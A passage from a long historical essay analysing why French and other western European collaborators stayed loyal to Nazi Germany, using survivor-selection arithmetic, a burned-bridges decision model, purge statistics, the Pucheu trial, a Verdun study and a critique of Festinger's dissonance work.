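
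The Dutch and Scandinavians had also joined the SS differently from the French. Christensen and colleagues find that the Germanic volunteers were almost all genuine volunteers and generally wanted a National Socialist Europe, although Estes gives more weight to adventure, food and personal gain. Most of the French Charlemagne division had joined some other body and ended up in the SS later. The survivors of a Danish regiment in 1945 therefore came from a group that had been more committed than the French division even before anyone left either one.

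The Danes and Norwegians of the Nordland division fought beside the French in Berlin. According to Jewish Virtual Library, the division had 9,000 men in early December 1944, after months of heavy fighting in the Baltic region. It then sailed to Pomerania and fought its way back to Berlin. By the time Krukenberg took over, the regiments Norge and Danmark had each shrunk to roughly the size of a battalion, which normally means several hundred men. As with the French, most of these men were lost in battle. Norwegian recruits had become scarce much earlier because, according to Estes, Norwegians held back altogether after a first wave of enthusiasm.

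The Belgian SS units, Flemish and Walloon, were fighting on the Oder, north-east of Berlin, in April. Many of the Dutch stayed in the Netherlands, serving in the Landstorm Nederland, a poorly trained defence force. Because the German command had put these men elsewhere, a count of the foreigners in Berlin would make Belgians and Dutchmen look far less loyal to Germany than Frenchmen.

Losses like these began long before Germany was losing. The Dutch legion went to the Leningrad front in January 1942. By late July it had lost 325 dead, 45 missing and 856 wounded, and could put only about 570 men into the line. Many of the 1941 volunteers were out of the war before anyone had much reason to abandon Germany.

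### Selection and its arithmetic

Selection, the departure of the less committed, can make a group look as if it has radicalised when nobody in it has changed.

Suppose that 1,000 men join a militia and 200 of them are believers. Each month, 5 per cent of the believers and 20 per cent of the others leave. After a year, about 108 believers and 55 others remain. The believers' share has risen from 20 to 66 per cent, although no one has changed his mind.

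The believers' share grows only because the two groups leave at different rates, so a very small remnant is not necessarily a very committed one. If everyone had left at 20 per cent a month, fewer than 70 men would remain after a year, but believers would still make up a fifth of them. Artillery losses are closer to this case. If a bombardment killed nine-tenths of the 163 men at random, about 16 would be left, and roughly two-thirds of them would still be believers.

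Battle can instead leave a unit less committed. In Galicia, the French battalion's officers suffered heavier losses than its men, with 15 of 18 killed or wounded. If the keenest men took the greatest risks, the survivors would have been less committed on average than the battalion was before the fighting.

The two obvious percentages therefore look much less informative. About 300 men out of 7,340 is 4 per cent. The 2,500 miliciens in the Charlemagne division were between 8 and 10 per cent of the 25,000 to 30,000 people in the Milice.

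The 4 per cent leaves out everyone whom Soviet troops had killed, wounded or captured in Pomerania, including men who would gladly have gone to Berlin. It also leaves out volunteers who could not go because the lorries were full. The 7,340 includes thousands of men whom the SS had taken from other services without giving them much choice, so it is not a count of people loyal to the SS.

The Milice figure has different faults. The total of 25,000 to 30,000 includes many who were members only on paper. The same 2,500 men would be 31 per cent of the roughly 8,000 miliciens who carried arms in France, and 71 per cent of the 3,500 armed men who reached Ulm. None of these percentages measures loyalty, because Milice chiefs had pressed many of the 2,500 to enlist. The 2,500 also excludes committed men who went elsewhere, such as those in Darnand's battalion in Italy and the agents who parachuted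 into France.

The closest we have to a real rate comes from April 1945, when Krukenberg let a known group choose whether to stay in combat duty. Between 43 and 64 per cent stayed, depending on the account. But this covers only people who had joined the SS or let it absorb them, had survived Pomerania and had not already run away. The rate among the collaborationists of 1942 would be far lower, but nobody has the figures to calculate it.

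### What the last few hundred can tell us about the rest

The men in Berlin show that some Frenchmen went on fighting for Germany when its defeat was days away and their own commander had offered them a way to stop. Any theory that everyone abandons a losing side once they can do so safely has to explain these men. But there were so few of them, and their arrival in Berlin depended so much on chance, that they cannot show how common such people were.

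They are also a poor guide to the men who enlisted in 1941. The LVF accepted 5,800 Frenchmen in all, and at most 1,200 of them were in the division in February 1945. The legion had fewer than 800 men in October 1942, so at least a third of those 1,200 must have joined later or come back from hospital or leave. A man from the legion who fought in Berlin could easily have signed up in 1943, when the war looked very different.

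Memoirs come from an even smaller group, since an author had to survive the battle, captivity and a French trial, and then want to tell the story. A conscripted driver who hid in Pomerania until the Russians found him was much less likely to write one. *The French who fought for Hitler* (Carrard, 2010) uses such memoirs to examine how the volunteers justified enlisting and fighting to the end. The memoirs are good evidence of what their writers wanted readers to believe decades later.

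Individual careers are better evidence of radicalisation than head counts. Fenet had been a Milice commander in the department of Ain, north of Lyon. He transferred to the SS after it began to accept Frenchmen in July 1943, and he was still leading a battalion in Berlin at the end of April 1945. He moved closer to Germany as its chances of winning fell. Some of the men he led there may have signed on years earlier to drive lorries for the German air force, and we can't tell from their presence in Berlin when, or whether, their loyalties hardened.

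## Burned bridges and fear of punishment

Many collaborators still serving Germany after the summer of 1944 had good reason to fear what would happen to them if they stopped. But fear alone doesn't explain why they stayed, because someone afraid of the winning side can try to join it while it still has a use for him, as Admiral Darlan did in Algiers. We also need to know whether changing sides would have made them safer.

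### Fear and burned bridges

Fear of punishment is about how bad defeat would be for a person, while burned bridges are about how much of that he could still avoid by defecting. A part-time milicien in Toulouse who had only attended meetings could be terrified in July 1944 and still have a way out, because a local Resistance group might take him. One of the torturers at the château de Ferron may have been calmer by temperament, but he would have found it harder to defect because any former prisoner would have recognised him.

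The economist Thomas Schelling made burned bridges a standard example in the theory of bargaining. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he discusses armies that give up their own line of retreat. An enemy who sees that the soldiers will have to fight may decide that attacking them isn't worth the losses. Losing a choice can therefore be an advantage if the other side notices and is willing to back off.

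Collaborators gained nothing from the enemy by burning their bridges, since the Allies were not going to back off just because the Milice had nowhere to go. But they may have gained something from their own side. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The kidnapper has little reason to trust the victim's promise of silence unless he knows a guilty secret about the victim. A victim with no such secret could make his promise believable by committing a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him.

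Darnand's SS oath may have worked in a similar way. The SS had the guns he wanted, and once Paris radio had announced his enlistment, he could hardly take those guns to de Gaulle. Nothing shows that he or the SS saw the oath this way, and the exchange of recruits for weapons is enough to explain the deal.

### A model of the choice

Suppose that a collaborator must either stay with the Germans or defect, and doesn't know who will win. Let p be the chance of a German victory as he sees it. Four other quantities matter:

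- W is what he gains from having stayed if Germany wins.
- G is what he loses from having defected if Germany wins.
- S is what he loses if he is still serving when Germany is defeated.
- D is what he loses if he defected before the defeat.

Staying is worth pW − (1−p)S on average, and defecting is worth −pG − (1−p)D. Staying is therefore better when

p(W+G) > (1−p)(S−D).

The left side is the advantage of having stayed if Germany wins, and the right side is the advantage of having left if it loses, each weighted by the probability of that outcome. S−D is the leniency gap.

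Suppose death counts as 100, W is 20, and G and S are both 100. If D is 40, he stays as long as 120p > 60(1−p), or p > 1/3.

| Loss after defecting (D) | Leniency gap (S−D) | He leaves once p falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 90 | 10 | about 8% |
| 100 | 0 | never |

With these invented numbers, two men who judged the war in the same way could act differently. If both gave Germany a 20 per cent chance in early 1944, the man with a D of 40 would already have left, while the man with a D of 90 would stay until Germany's position was almost hopeless.

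They also show why fear isn't enough to stop people defecting, and why harsh punishment keeps them in place only when it falls on defectors too. A man who expects to lose 60 if he stays until the defeat and 40 if he defects will leave once p falls below 14 per cent. If he then comes to expect a harsher purge for everyone, with losses of 100 and 80, he is much more frightened but still leaves at 14 per cent. If he expects the harsher treatment only for those who stay, with losses of 100 and 40, he leaves earlier, at 33 per cent.

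D also depends on trust. Suppose the Free French offer a man treatment that he would count as a loss of 40, but he thinks there is an even chance that they will shoot him anyway. His expected loss from defecting, D, is then 70, and he stays until p falls below 20 per cent. If he thinks there is only a one-in-six chance that they will keep their promise, D is 90.

The model also implies that the threat of punishment stops deterring violence once a man already faces the maximum. Suppose that each grave crime adds 30 to his punishment at defeat, up to a maximum of 100, which represents execution. After three crimes he faces 90, so a fourth adds only 10 and any further crime adds nothing. Economists call this a loss of marginal deterrence. For example, if thieves are hanged just as murderers are, the threat of hanging gives a thief no reason to spare a witness.

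But a crime that makes no difference to a man who is certain to stay can greatly worsen the prospects of one who might leave. Suppose local resisters will shoot every milicien they find in uniform at the defeat, so S is 100 for all of them, while D is still 40 for one who has never hurt anybody. If he murders a prisoner, S stays at 100, but he may lose his chance to change sides. Someone thinking of leaving therefore has a strong reason to refuse the worst jobs, which would then fall to people who have given up on leaving.

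### The warnings of 1943

In September 1943 the French Committee of National Liberation, the Free French authority in Algiers, decreed that it would try all Vichy ministers for treason. A minister who had resigned or wanted to change sides was just as liable as one still in office. In the model, the decree raised S and D together, so it gave former ministers a reason to be afraid but no reason to change sides.

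Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin issued a more discriminating warning on 1 November, in a declaration on atrocities that followed a conference in Moscow. They promised that Germans responsible for massacres and executions would stand trial in the countries where they had committed them, and warned those who had not yet shed innocent blood not to start. This kept some marginal deterrence, since a man who had not yet done so still had something to lose. But the declaration was about Germans, so a milicien had to guess how it applied to him.

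Neither warning can explain Darnand's oath to Hitler, because he had already sworn it in August. Resignations from the Milice in the south-west did peak in September, but the forged death threats are a more likely cause than the Algiers decree, which concerned ministers.

### Pierre Pucheu

Pierre Pucheu was the first prominent man to test the Algiers decree. He was a steel industrialist and former member of Doriot's PPF who served as Vichy's interior minister from July 1941 to April 1942. In October 1941, after resisters had killed German officers, he selected hostages for the Germans to execute. *Most Hated Man in France on Trial* (Manawatu Times, 1944), published when his trial opened, put the number of hostages at 60, while later accounts give 89.

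Pucheu left for Spain just after the Allied landings in North Africa. General Henri Giraud took charge of the French forces in North Africa after Darlan's assassination. According to a hostile article on the Marxists Internet Archive, Giraud later testified in court that Pucheu had asked him for an interview towards the end of 1942, believing that the time for waiting to see who would win was over. Giraud promised him safe passage. Pucheu reached Casablanca in May 1943, expecting to serve as a reserve officer.

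By then de Gaulle was overtaking Giraud as leader of the French in North Africa. The authorities arrested Pucheu despite his safe-conduct and moved him to Algiers in October. The archive listing in EHRI's *procès Pucheu* dates his trial to 4–11 March 1944. Time's *France* lists the charges as defeatism, betraying the nation, murdering resisters and hounding French workers on Germany's behalf. Pucheu denied the court's right to try him and said he had helped the Resistance leader Henri Frenay escape from occupied France. Giraud asked the judges to wait until France was free. They refused, and a firing squad shot Pucheu on 20 March.

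Giraud soon lost his own position. AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans sympathetic to him, writes that his opponents used the Pucheu affair to hasten his removal from command that April. Pucheu had obtained his promise from a man who was losing power, and de Gaulle, who had promised nothing, declined to honour it. Any collaborator who wanted to defect in 1943 had the same problem, because he needed the protection of whoever would govern France at the end of the war and could only guess who that would be.

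De Gaulle also had reasons not to be lenient. Time reported that the Resistance's council inside France had condemned Pucheu to death long before the trial. Sparing him might have attracted other defectors, but it would have angered those already fighting for de Gaulle, some of whom had lost friends among the hostages.

### What other collaborators made of his death

The best evidence of how people in France saw Pucheu's execution is an opinion poll that resisters carried out during the German occupation. Grémy (2016), in *Les sondages clandestins de la Résistance*, identifies the organiser as Max Barioux, a resister who ran a secret polling service. The service's report, *Le procès Pucheu* (1944), is dated 18 May, two months after Pucheu's death. It found that 60 per cent of those questioned approved of the execution and 40 per cent did not.

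Approval of the execution was 91 per cent among resisters but only 44 per cent among civil servants. Barioux's service attributed the civil servants' hostility to the fact that they were more or less directly threatened themselves. Some respondents who had dabbled in collaboration objected, among other things, that the execution discouraged others like Pucheu from changing sides. The model predicts this effect when people see the victors break a promise. But the report doesn't give the number of people who raised this objection, and anyone with a compromised past had an interest in arguing for leniency. The service put the uncertainty in its results at about 10 per cent.

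The behaviour of miliciens gives less support to the idea that Pucheu's death stopped collaborators from leaving. In the south-west, resignations picked up again after April 1944, and dozens of members joined the Resistance that summer. The Normandy landings and the June call-up drove many of them out, so Pucheu's death may still have deterred others. But those who left evidently didn't expect to meet the same fate as a former minister.

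They were probably right, since Pucheu's crimes were unusual even among ministers. Marcel Peyrouton had also been Vichy's interior minister, in 1940 and 1941, and in January 1943 he became governor-general of Algeria under the French authorities working with the Allies. The Free French arrested him too at the end of that year, but a court acquitted him in 1948. The two cases might suggest that Pucheu's role in the killing of hostages counted against him more than his office did, but a collaborator in 1944 could not have known that Peyrouton would be acquitted.

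### Darnand's reported approach to the Free French

Darnand, who came to personify the most committed collaborators, may have tried to change sides by offering his services to the Free French in the summer of 1943, before he committed most of his crimes. If so, this suggests that he lost his way out partly because the Free French turned him down.

The evidence that Darnand tried to join the Resistance is poor. An older copy of Wikipedia's *Joseph Darnand* states that he turned to Germany for good "after failing to join the Resistance" and became an SS officer the following month, which would date the attempt to July 1943. It gives no source, and Wikipedia's editors have since removed the sentence.

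The American intelligence cards that the CIA declassified don't mention an approach, though they record much gossip, including the name of his supposed mistress. This isn't conclusive, since he would have approached de Gaulle's people, not the Americans. The cards do show what sort of welcome he could have expected. According to one, he slapped a colonel of French military intelligence in 1941 in a quarrel connected with that service's help for the Allies. According to another, from July 1943, he was to blame for sending French troops to fight the Allies in North Africa.

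There is also some evidence against the story, but it is no stronger than the evidence for it. In the French Ministry of Defence's digital library, the catalogue summary of a biography by Éric Alary describes Darnand as joining unlimited collaboration "sans rechigner", or without balking. This is only a summary, and it is hard to reconcile with Darnand's earlier refusal to let his men join an SS unit that might fight other Frenchmen.

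The approach is plausible, given how desperate Darnand was for weapons and how badly the war was going for Germany by July. It also fits his indirect contacts with the Resistance a year later, for which Berrardelli's account is a better source. But it is too uncertain to count as evidence that rejection made him more extreme. Even if it happened, the Free French may have refused him because of his own earlier actions.

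### The prisoners at Le Grand-Bornand and in Bavaria

The miliciens of Haute-Savoie, in the Alps, surrendered in August 1944 when the German garrison there gave up. The Resistance took about a hundred of them to the village of Le Grand-Bornand, tried them in a hasty court martial, shot 76 on 24 August and acquitted the rest. The Milice had attacked the plateau of Glières, a few kilometres away, five months before.

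On 8 May 1945, the day Germany surrendered, soldiers of the French 2nd Armoured Division shot twelve French SS prisoners without trial near Bad Reichenhall in Bavaria. American troops had captured the men and handed them over.

Both episodes show that losing could be fatal, but they are weak evidence about burned bridges. The prisoners had surrendered or fallen into Allied hands after Germany had lost locally. They hadn't changed sides before then, so their deaths are evidence about S, not D. If the men at Le Grand-Bornand had joined the Resistance in June, some might have lived.

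The timing also limits how much these killings could have influenced anyone. The Milice column left Toulouse on 18 August, six days before the executions at Le Grand-Bornand. News of the executions may have discouraged miliciens in Germany from going home that winter. The shootings in Bavaria came after the last French SS men in Berlin had surrendered.

### How many collaborators the purge killed

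The purge killed far fewer people than many collaborators had feared. The Belgian court figures below come from Conway's *Justice in Post-War Belgium* (1997), and the last row uses De Jonghe's estimates.

| | France | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | about 300,000 | 405,067 |
| Death sentences | 6,763 | 2,940 |
| Executions | 791 | 242 |
| Share of death sentences carried out | 12% | 8% |
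| Killings outside the courts, including during the occupation | about 9,000 | 900 to 950 |

The French share is misleadingly low, because 3,910 of those death sentences were passed on people who were dead, in hiding or abroad. Of the 2,853 condemned people in custody, about 28 per cent were shot, so even they were more likely to live than to be executed.

Most of the killing in France happened outside the courts. Many of the 9,000 or so victims died before the liberation, when the Resistance was fighting an armed enemy. Rousso cites research covering most departments that found only some 1,380 killings after the liberation. Writers hostile to the purge later claimed 100,000 deaths or more. In Belgium, Conway notes, some middle-class people had expected a massacre like that of French Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572, but the crowds mostly arrested collaborators and handed them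 to the authorities.

Lemmes counts 250,000 people as collaborationists at some point in the war. The French victims would have been about 4 per cent of that number even if they had all been collaborationists, and not all of them were. But the risk varied enormously. At Le Grand-Bornand roughly three-quarters of the prisoners died. In August 1944 an armed milicien could realistically expect local resisters to shoot him if they caught him.

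A collaborator's chances improved quickly with time. Amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953 freed most of the collaborators still in French prisons, and by 1956 fewer than a hundred remained. Belgium never declared an amnesty, but it released many prisoners in the early 1950s. Nobody deciding whether to flee in 1944 could have known this. Until at least the summer of 1945, Belgians kept demanding harsher punishment than any major party was prepared to offer.

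Henri Fenet, who led the French SS battalion in Berlin, benefited from the delay. The British captured him in northern Germany. If the 2nd Armoured Division had captured him in May 1945, he might have been killed. The British handed him to the Soviets, who treated his wounded foot and later released him. The French arrested him when he came home, and a court sentenced him to twenty years' hard labour in 1949, but he was free by 1959. He ran a small car business, appeared in documentaries about the war and died in 2002, aged 83.

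### How large the leniency gap was

Measuring the gap fairly would require comparing people with similar records, some of whom changed sides and some of whom didn't. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for the Milice, and individual cases give only a rough idea of the gap.

| Person | What he did | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Pucheu | Went over to Giraud in May 1943 | Firing squad, March 1944 |
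| Peyrouton | Governed Algeria from January 1943 | Arrested; acquitted in 1948 |
| Jean Darvoy | Left the Milice convoy in August 1944 and fought in the French army | Seven years' forced labour |
| Colonel Airaud | Offered to surrender the Tarbes Milice in August 1944 | Dead by the end of October 1944 |
| Darnand | Served until the defeat | Firing squad, October 1945 |
| Fenet | Served until the defeat | Twenty years' hard labour; released in 1959 |

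Darvoy and Airaud make the most useful comparison because both were miliciens in the south-west who tried to get out in the same month. Darvoy had a bad record but received only a prison term. He had joined the Resistance on his own in a different town, and could show the court that he had fought against Germany for months. Airaud waited until his side had lost, then offered to surrender to people who knew who he was. Rank also mattered, since Airaud was the local chief.

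Part of Darvoy's advantage came from timing. The gendarmes didn't find him until October 1945, when the courts had largely replaced the liberation tribunals. A milicien who had hidden in a barn for the same fourteen months might have received a similar sentence without helping the Allies. If so, the reward for defecting was smaller than it looks.

In less serious cases, French law allowed the courts to strip a collaborator of his civil rights and then restore them because he had helped the Resistance. The High Court did this in 1949 for René Bousquet, who had run Vichy's police before Darnand and organised the mass arrest of Jews in Paris in July 1942. It sentenced him to five years' loss of civil rights and lifted the penalty at once. Bousquet was at least as guilty as Pucheu, but he had friends in the Resistance and was tried five years later.

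So the gap was probably large for ordinary members who left early and could prove that they had helped, and small for local chiefs and for men whom former prisoners could identify. That fits the pattern of who left, and it also means that many people could have got out more safely than they thought. But neither the Resistance nor the Free French could make a reliable promise to a milicien in a provincial town, and the man who had received the most famous promise was executed by firing squad.

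### The option of hiding

The model leaves out the option of hiding, which saved Paul Touvier, the most notorious survivor of the Milice. He neither defected nor fought on in Germany. French courts sentenced him to death in his absence in 1946 and 1947, but he stayed hidden until the sentences expired in 1967. In the 1990s he went to prison for the Rillieux murders, and he died there in 1996.

The calculation changes a great deal if a collaborator can also hide. Suppose he loses 30 by hiding if Germany wins, because the Milice will treat him as a deserter, and 60 if it is defeated, because someone may find him. Staying is then better than hiding only while 50p is greater than 40(1−p), where p is Germany's chance of winning. He should therefore hide once that chance falls below 44 per cent, even if defecting would mean certain death. On these numbers, someone with no hope of forgiveness leaves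 earlier than the man in the first example who could expect it.

Burned bridges therefore explain staying only for people who couldn't hide either. Catholic clergy sheltered Touvier, but a young Franc-Garde from a small town might have had nobody to hide him. One who had brought his wife and parents along could hardly disappear with all of them. If such a man would lose 95 by hiding at the defeat, instead of 60, he stays until p falls to about 9 per cent. About a third of the people Berrardelli traced leaving Toulouse slipped away on the road, so for many of them disappearing was at least worth trying.

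### Why the model explains staying better than cruelty

The model shows why a man with no way out might lose nothing by committing one more crime, but he would also need a reason to commit it, and the model doesn't include one.

His situation did give him some reasons for violence. He might kill witnesses, or try to prove his loyalty to the Germans because his food and his family's safety depended on them. A German victory also mattered greatly to him. With W at 20 and S at 100, victory is worth 120 more to him than defeat, so raising Germany's chances by one percentage point would be worth 1.2. But a single squad in Tarn-et-Garonne could not raise them by nearly that much. A stake in German victory might explain why the Milice's leaders wanted to crush the Resistance, but not why one of their men would torture a prisoner in a bathtub or murder Jews who were no threat to him.

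Most of the condemned men in French custody escaped execution, so further crimes could make the difference between a commuted sentence and a firing squad. A milicien who foresaw this would have had a reason to hold back until the end. Having nothing to lose could explain his violence only if he believed he would be killed whatever he did. Many may have believed this by August 1944, but the Milice had killed Maurice Sarraut and Victor Basch months earlier, when its members could still hope for a negotiated peace.

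Krukenberg's offer of April 1945, which let French SS men leave combat for a construction battalion, is the hardest case for the model. Those who accepted hadn't defected, so they would face much the same French courts as those who kept fighting, but they were much less likely to die first. By then Germany had practically no chance of winning. Unless some of the men preferred death in battle to a French firing squad, fear of punishment should have led nearly all of them to accept, yet about half refused.

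## Conviction, comrades and compulsion

The French SS men who turned down the chance to leave combat in April 1945 probably had reasons beyond fear of punishment to keep fighting. It helps to separate four reasons, because each would lead different people to stay, and at different times.

| Reason | Why he stays | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | He wants Germany to win, or communism to lose, whatever it costs him | He held these views before he joined, and he takes risks that nobody forces on him | He leaves once the job stops paying or protecting him |
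| Self-justification | He has come to believe in the cause because he needs his past acts to have been right | His views harden after his acts | His views were just as strong beforehand |
| Comrades | He won't abandon particular people | Men stay or leave in groups | He fights just as hard among strangers |
| Compulsion | Someone would punish him for leaving, or he would go hungry | He leaves once the threat or the need has gone | He turns down a safe way out |

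The same man could have had all four reasons at different times. He might have joined the Milice for the wage, come to believe in it after his first raids, and found by the winter of 1944 that he couldn't leave without abandoning his brother.

### Service under Pétain at Verdun

*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023) examines where collaborators' convictions came from. It compares French towns and villages whose men had served under Philippe Pétain at Verdun with those whose men had not. The ten-month battle in 1916 made Pétain a national hero.

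Pétain directly commanded the battle of Verdun only from 26 February to 1 May. Each regiment had originally drawn its men from a particular area, but the army treated its line regiments as interchangeable and rotated them through Verdun to rest them. In principle, then, a village's politics did not affect whether its regiment arrived in April, under Pétain, or in June, under another general. If the two groups of villages later behaved differently, service under Pétain is a plausible cause.

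The comparison covers 34,947 municipalities, the smallest units of French local government. About 93 per cent of them had men in regiments that served at Verdun, and 57 per cent had men in regiments that served there under Pétain. The researchers counted collaborators using a French military intelligence list from the end of the Second World War. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, puts the number of names at 95,314.

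Municipalities linked to Pétain at Verdun produced 7 to 9 per cent more collaborators per head than similar municipalities in the same department, according to *Heroes and Villains* (quoted in a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, 2024). The increase was similar for joining fascist parties, enlisting in German forces, joining paramilitary groups and collaborating economically.

The same places had voted much like the others in 1914, but by 1919 the left's share of the vote there was 11 per cent lower. In 1936 Pétain gave a front-page interview two days before the second round of the parliamentary election, hoping to stop the left-wing Popular Front. The municipalities linked to him swung 7 percentage points from left to right between the two rounds, a week apart.

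Other kinds of war service don't seem to have had this effect. Cagé and colleagues found no significant increase in collaboration in places whose regiments had fought at Verdun just after Pétain's promotion, had served under him before or after the battle, or had fought in other famous battles, such as the Marne. Pétain's regiments at Verdun had not suffered unusually heavy losses, so the brutality of the fighting probably doesn't explain the effect.

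Cagé and colleagues also try to explain why these communities still supported the regime in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was clearly losing. Veterans of Verdun had a reputation as heroes, which made their neighbours more willing to trust their political judgement. They shared that reputation with Pétain, so they had more to lose than other people by turning against him. If the country came to see him as a traitor, their own standing would fall. They could protect their reputation by joining organisations that supported him, but each such step gave them more to lose by leaving. The researchers call the result "escalating commitments" in *Heroes and villains*, a VoxEU column for a general audience.

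This looks less like conviction than a milder form of being trapped by past choices, in which people risk their reputations instead of their lives. But Cagé and colleagues think the veterans' values changed too, because the difference in voting lasted after the war, when there was no longer a Vichy regime to defend.

Loyalty to Pétain explains less well what Milice members did from the summer of 1944 onward. Pétain rebuked the Milice in August and then refused to govern at Sigmaringen, so someone who had stayed in it out of loyalty to him had little reason to enlist in the SS that autumn. That loyalty may have led people to join the Milice, but its committed core kept going without him.

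### How far to trust the Verdun result

French historians have criticised both halves of the comparison. They argue that by 1916 the army had mixed men from different regions so thoroughly that a regiment's home town was a poor guide to where its men came from. Their example is Châteauroux, the home of the 90th infantry regiment. Among infantrymen of the 1914 intake who had passed through the town's recruiting office and had died by the end of 1916, only 10 per cent were serving in the 90th when they died. The historians also distrust the list of collaborators, because little is known about who compiled it and it names only 9,403 members of Jacques Doriot's PPF, which had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000.

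The researchers replied that the mixing of regiments makes them underestimate the real effect. Gelman agrees that this is true on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration, but says that other differences between regions can more easily hide the effect when it is underestimated.

The reply also implies a large effect. If Châteauroux was typical, only a tenth of a town's men served in its regiment. The measured difference between towns was 7 per cent, so a town whose men had all served under Pétain would have had something like 70 per cent more collaborators than a town where none had. That seems a lot to attribute to a few weeks under a general most of them probably never met.

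The *Online Appendix* to the published article addresses some of the other complaints. The researchers repeated the analysis with an American intelligence list and separate records of LVF volunteers, and found an increase of 6 to 7 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one doubtful list. They also compared the two groups of places on literacy, religion, schools, soil and many other characteristics. Within departments, three of the 46 comparisons show a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce two or three.

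Gelman still wouldn't take the collaborator figures very seriously. The list averages only 2.4 names per municipality, so small differences in how its compilers gathered names could produce the whole effect. This objection seems fair. The voting figures don't depend on any list and support the same conclusion, but they describe voters, very few of whom ever carried a gun for Germany.

Even if the effect is real, it is small. A place that would otherwise have had 100 collaborators had about 107, so around 93 per cent of them would have collaborated anyway. A nineteen-year-old who joined the Milice in 1944 was born nine years after the battle, so any influence on him must have come through his father, his teachers or his neighbours.

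More importantly, the study shows where collaborators came from, but not which of them stayed. Someone who joined the Milice in March 1943 and resigned that September could appear on the list beside someone who fought in Berlin. The dated resignations that Berrardelli found in court files would allow a better test of whether conviction kept people in. If miliciens from places linked to Pétain resigned later or less often than others, the case for conviction would be much stronger.

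### Reasons for joining and reasons for staying

Many miliciens must have stayed in the Milice for a different reason than the one they joined for. In the south-west, the most common motive for joining was to avoid compulsory labour in Germany. After the liberation, nobody could send a man from Toulouse to a German factory if he stayed in France, so this motive can't explain why he left with the Milice in August 1944.

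Memoirs tend to hide such changes. The French volunteers whose memoirs Carrard studied wanted to justify both enlisting and fighting to the end, so they had good reason to give the same motive for both. Saying that he had fought communism from start to finish would justify a volunteer's choices better than admitting that he joined because he was out of work and couldn't leave by the time he wanted to.

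Authors also had reasons to say they had stayed for their ideals rather than out of fear. Most had served their sentences or benefited from an amnesty, so admitting to their beliefs no longer put them in danger. Admitting that they had stayed because they were frightened or hungry would have made them look weak and their comrades' deaths look pointless. Men who were ashamed of having collaborated were less likely to write a book.

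Court files have the opposite bias, because defendants had reason to say they had acted out of hunger rather than belief. The true share of believers probably lies between what the two kinds of source suggest, but that range is very wide. Letters and diaries should be more reliable because their writers didn't know how the war would end. But soldiers knew that censors might read their letters, and a man writing to his mother had reasons to sound cheerful or brave.

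The SS promised its western European recruits a common struggle for a new Europe. Recruiters courted volunteers from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as "Germanic brothers", but the SS marginalised them in its command structure, separated them by language and never treated them as equals (Janz 2026, *A Brotherhood of Unequals*). Janz concludes that the project failed to produce ideological unity.

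If volunteers had stayed mainly because they believed in a European brotherhood, the way the Germans treated them should have driven many of them out. But other convictions could have kept them in. A volunteer could resent his German officers and still hate communism, or hope that Germany would reward his own national movement. Christensen and colleagues found that these volunteers generally wanted a National Socialist Europe when they joined, so many of them may have been disappointed believers.

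The choice of victims is better evidence of conviction than anything collaborators wrote about themselves. Some who hunted for Jewish families wanted money, and others wanted to please the Germans. But antisemitism is the simplest explanation for people who gave names without pay or orders, as the retired milicien in Tarn-et-Garonne seems to have done.

### Believing in order to justify oneself

People may also come to believe in a cause because they have already served it. In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to hold contradictory thoughts and try to resolve the contradiction. A milicien who thought of himself as a decent man but had just helped to beat a prisoner could do this by refusing to take part again. He could also decide that the prisoner was a terrorist who deserved worse, which would make the next beating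 easier.

If this theory is right, it would explain why collaborators grew crueller, which burned bridges do not. A man who justifies each act by hardening his views could become crueller even if nothing changed at the front.

Its most famous support comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which Festinger wrote with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens were sending her messages. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, the group had made little effort to attract followers until then, but now it announced that its goodness had saved the world and began looking for converts.

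Martin's followers resembled the collaborators who did more for Germany as it lost. One of them, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had lost his job for promoting the prophecy. "I've cut every bridge," he said that night, and added that he couldn't afford to doubt.

But the book's account is largely false. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the group had been recruiting for months. Laughead had published the prophecy in a UFO magazine in September and October, and Martin said aliens had told her to spread the news. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

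The researchers also helped to cause the behaviour they described. Martin thought that Riecken had a special spiritual status and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied with his speech about bridges. He was comforting a friend who seemed to be wavering, so we can't take the speech as a plain report of his own state of mind. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the message that the world had been spared.

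The group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. Martin told the editor of another UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly also lists four studies of other religious groups, published between 1962 and 1989, which found that failed predictions did not lead to more recruiting and sometimes reduced it.

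Kelly's claim that belief died is a little too strong. Martin went on channelling messages from aliens for decades. The Laugheads, who had given up more than most, never formally recanted and stayed in the same UFO circles. All three dropped the failed prediction but kept the related beliefs. Similarly, some SS veterans after 1945 could no longer promise a German victory but still presented the SS as an early defender of Europe against communism.

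Some of Martin's followers had left before the final deadline, so those who heard the new message were already the more committed ones. In a separate review, Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how often religious groups survive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are much easier to find than defunct ones. Anyone who studies loyalty to Germany by looking at the Frenchmen in Berlin could likewise overestimate how common it was.

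The laboratory evidence for dissonance has also weakened. In the usual experiment, psychologists ask students to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They remind some students that they are free to refuse, and instruct the others to write. The theory predicts that students who felt free will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that they had no choice.

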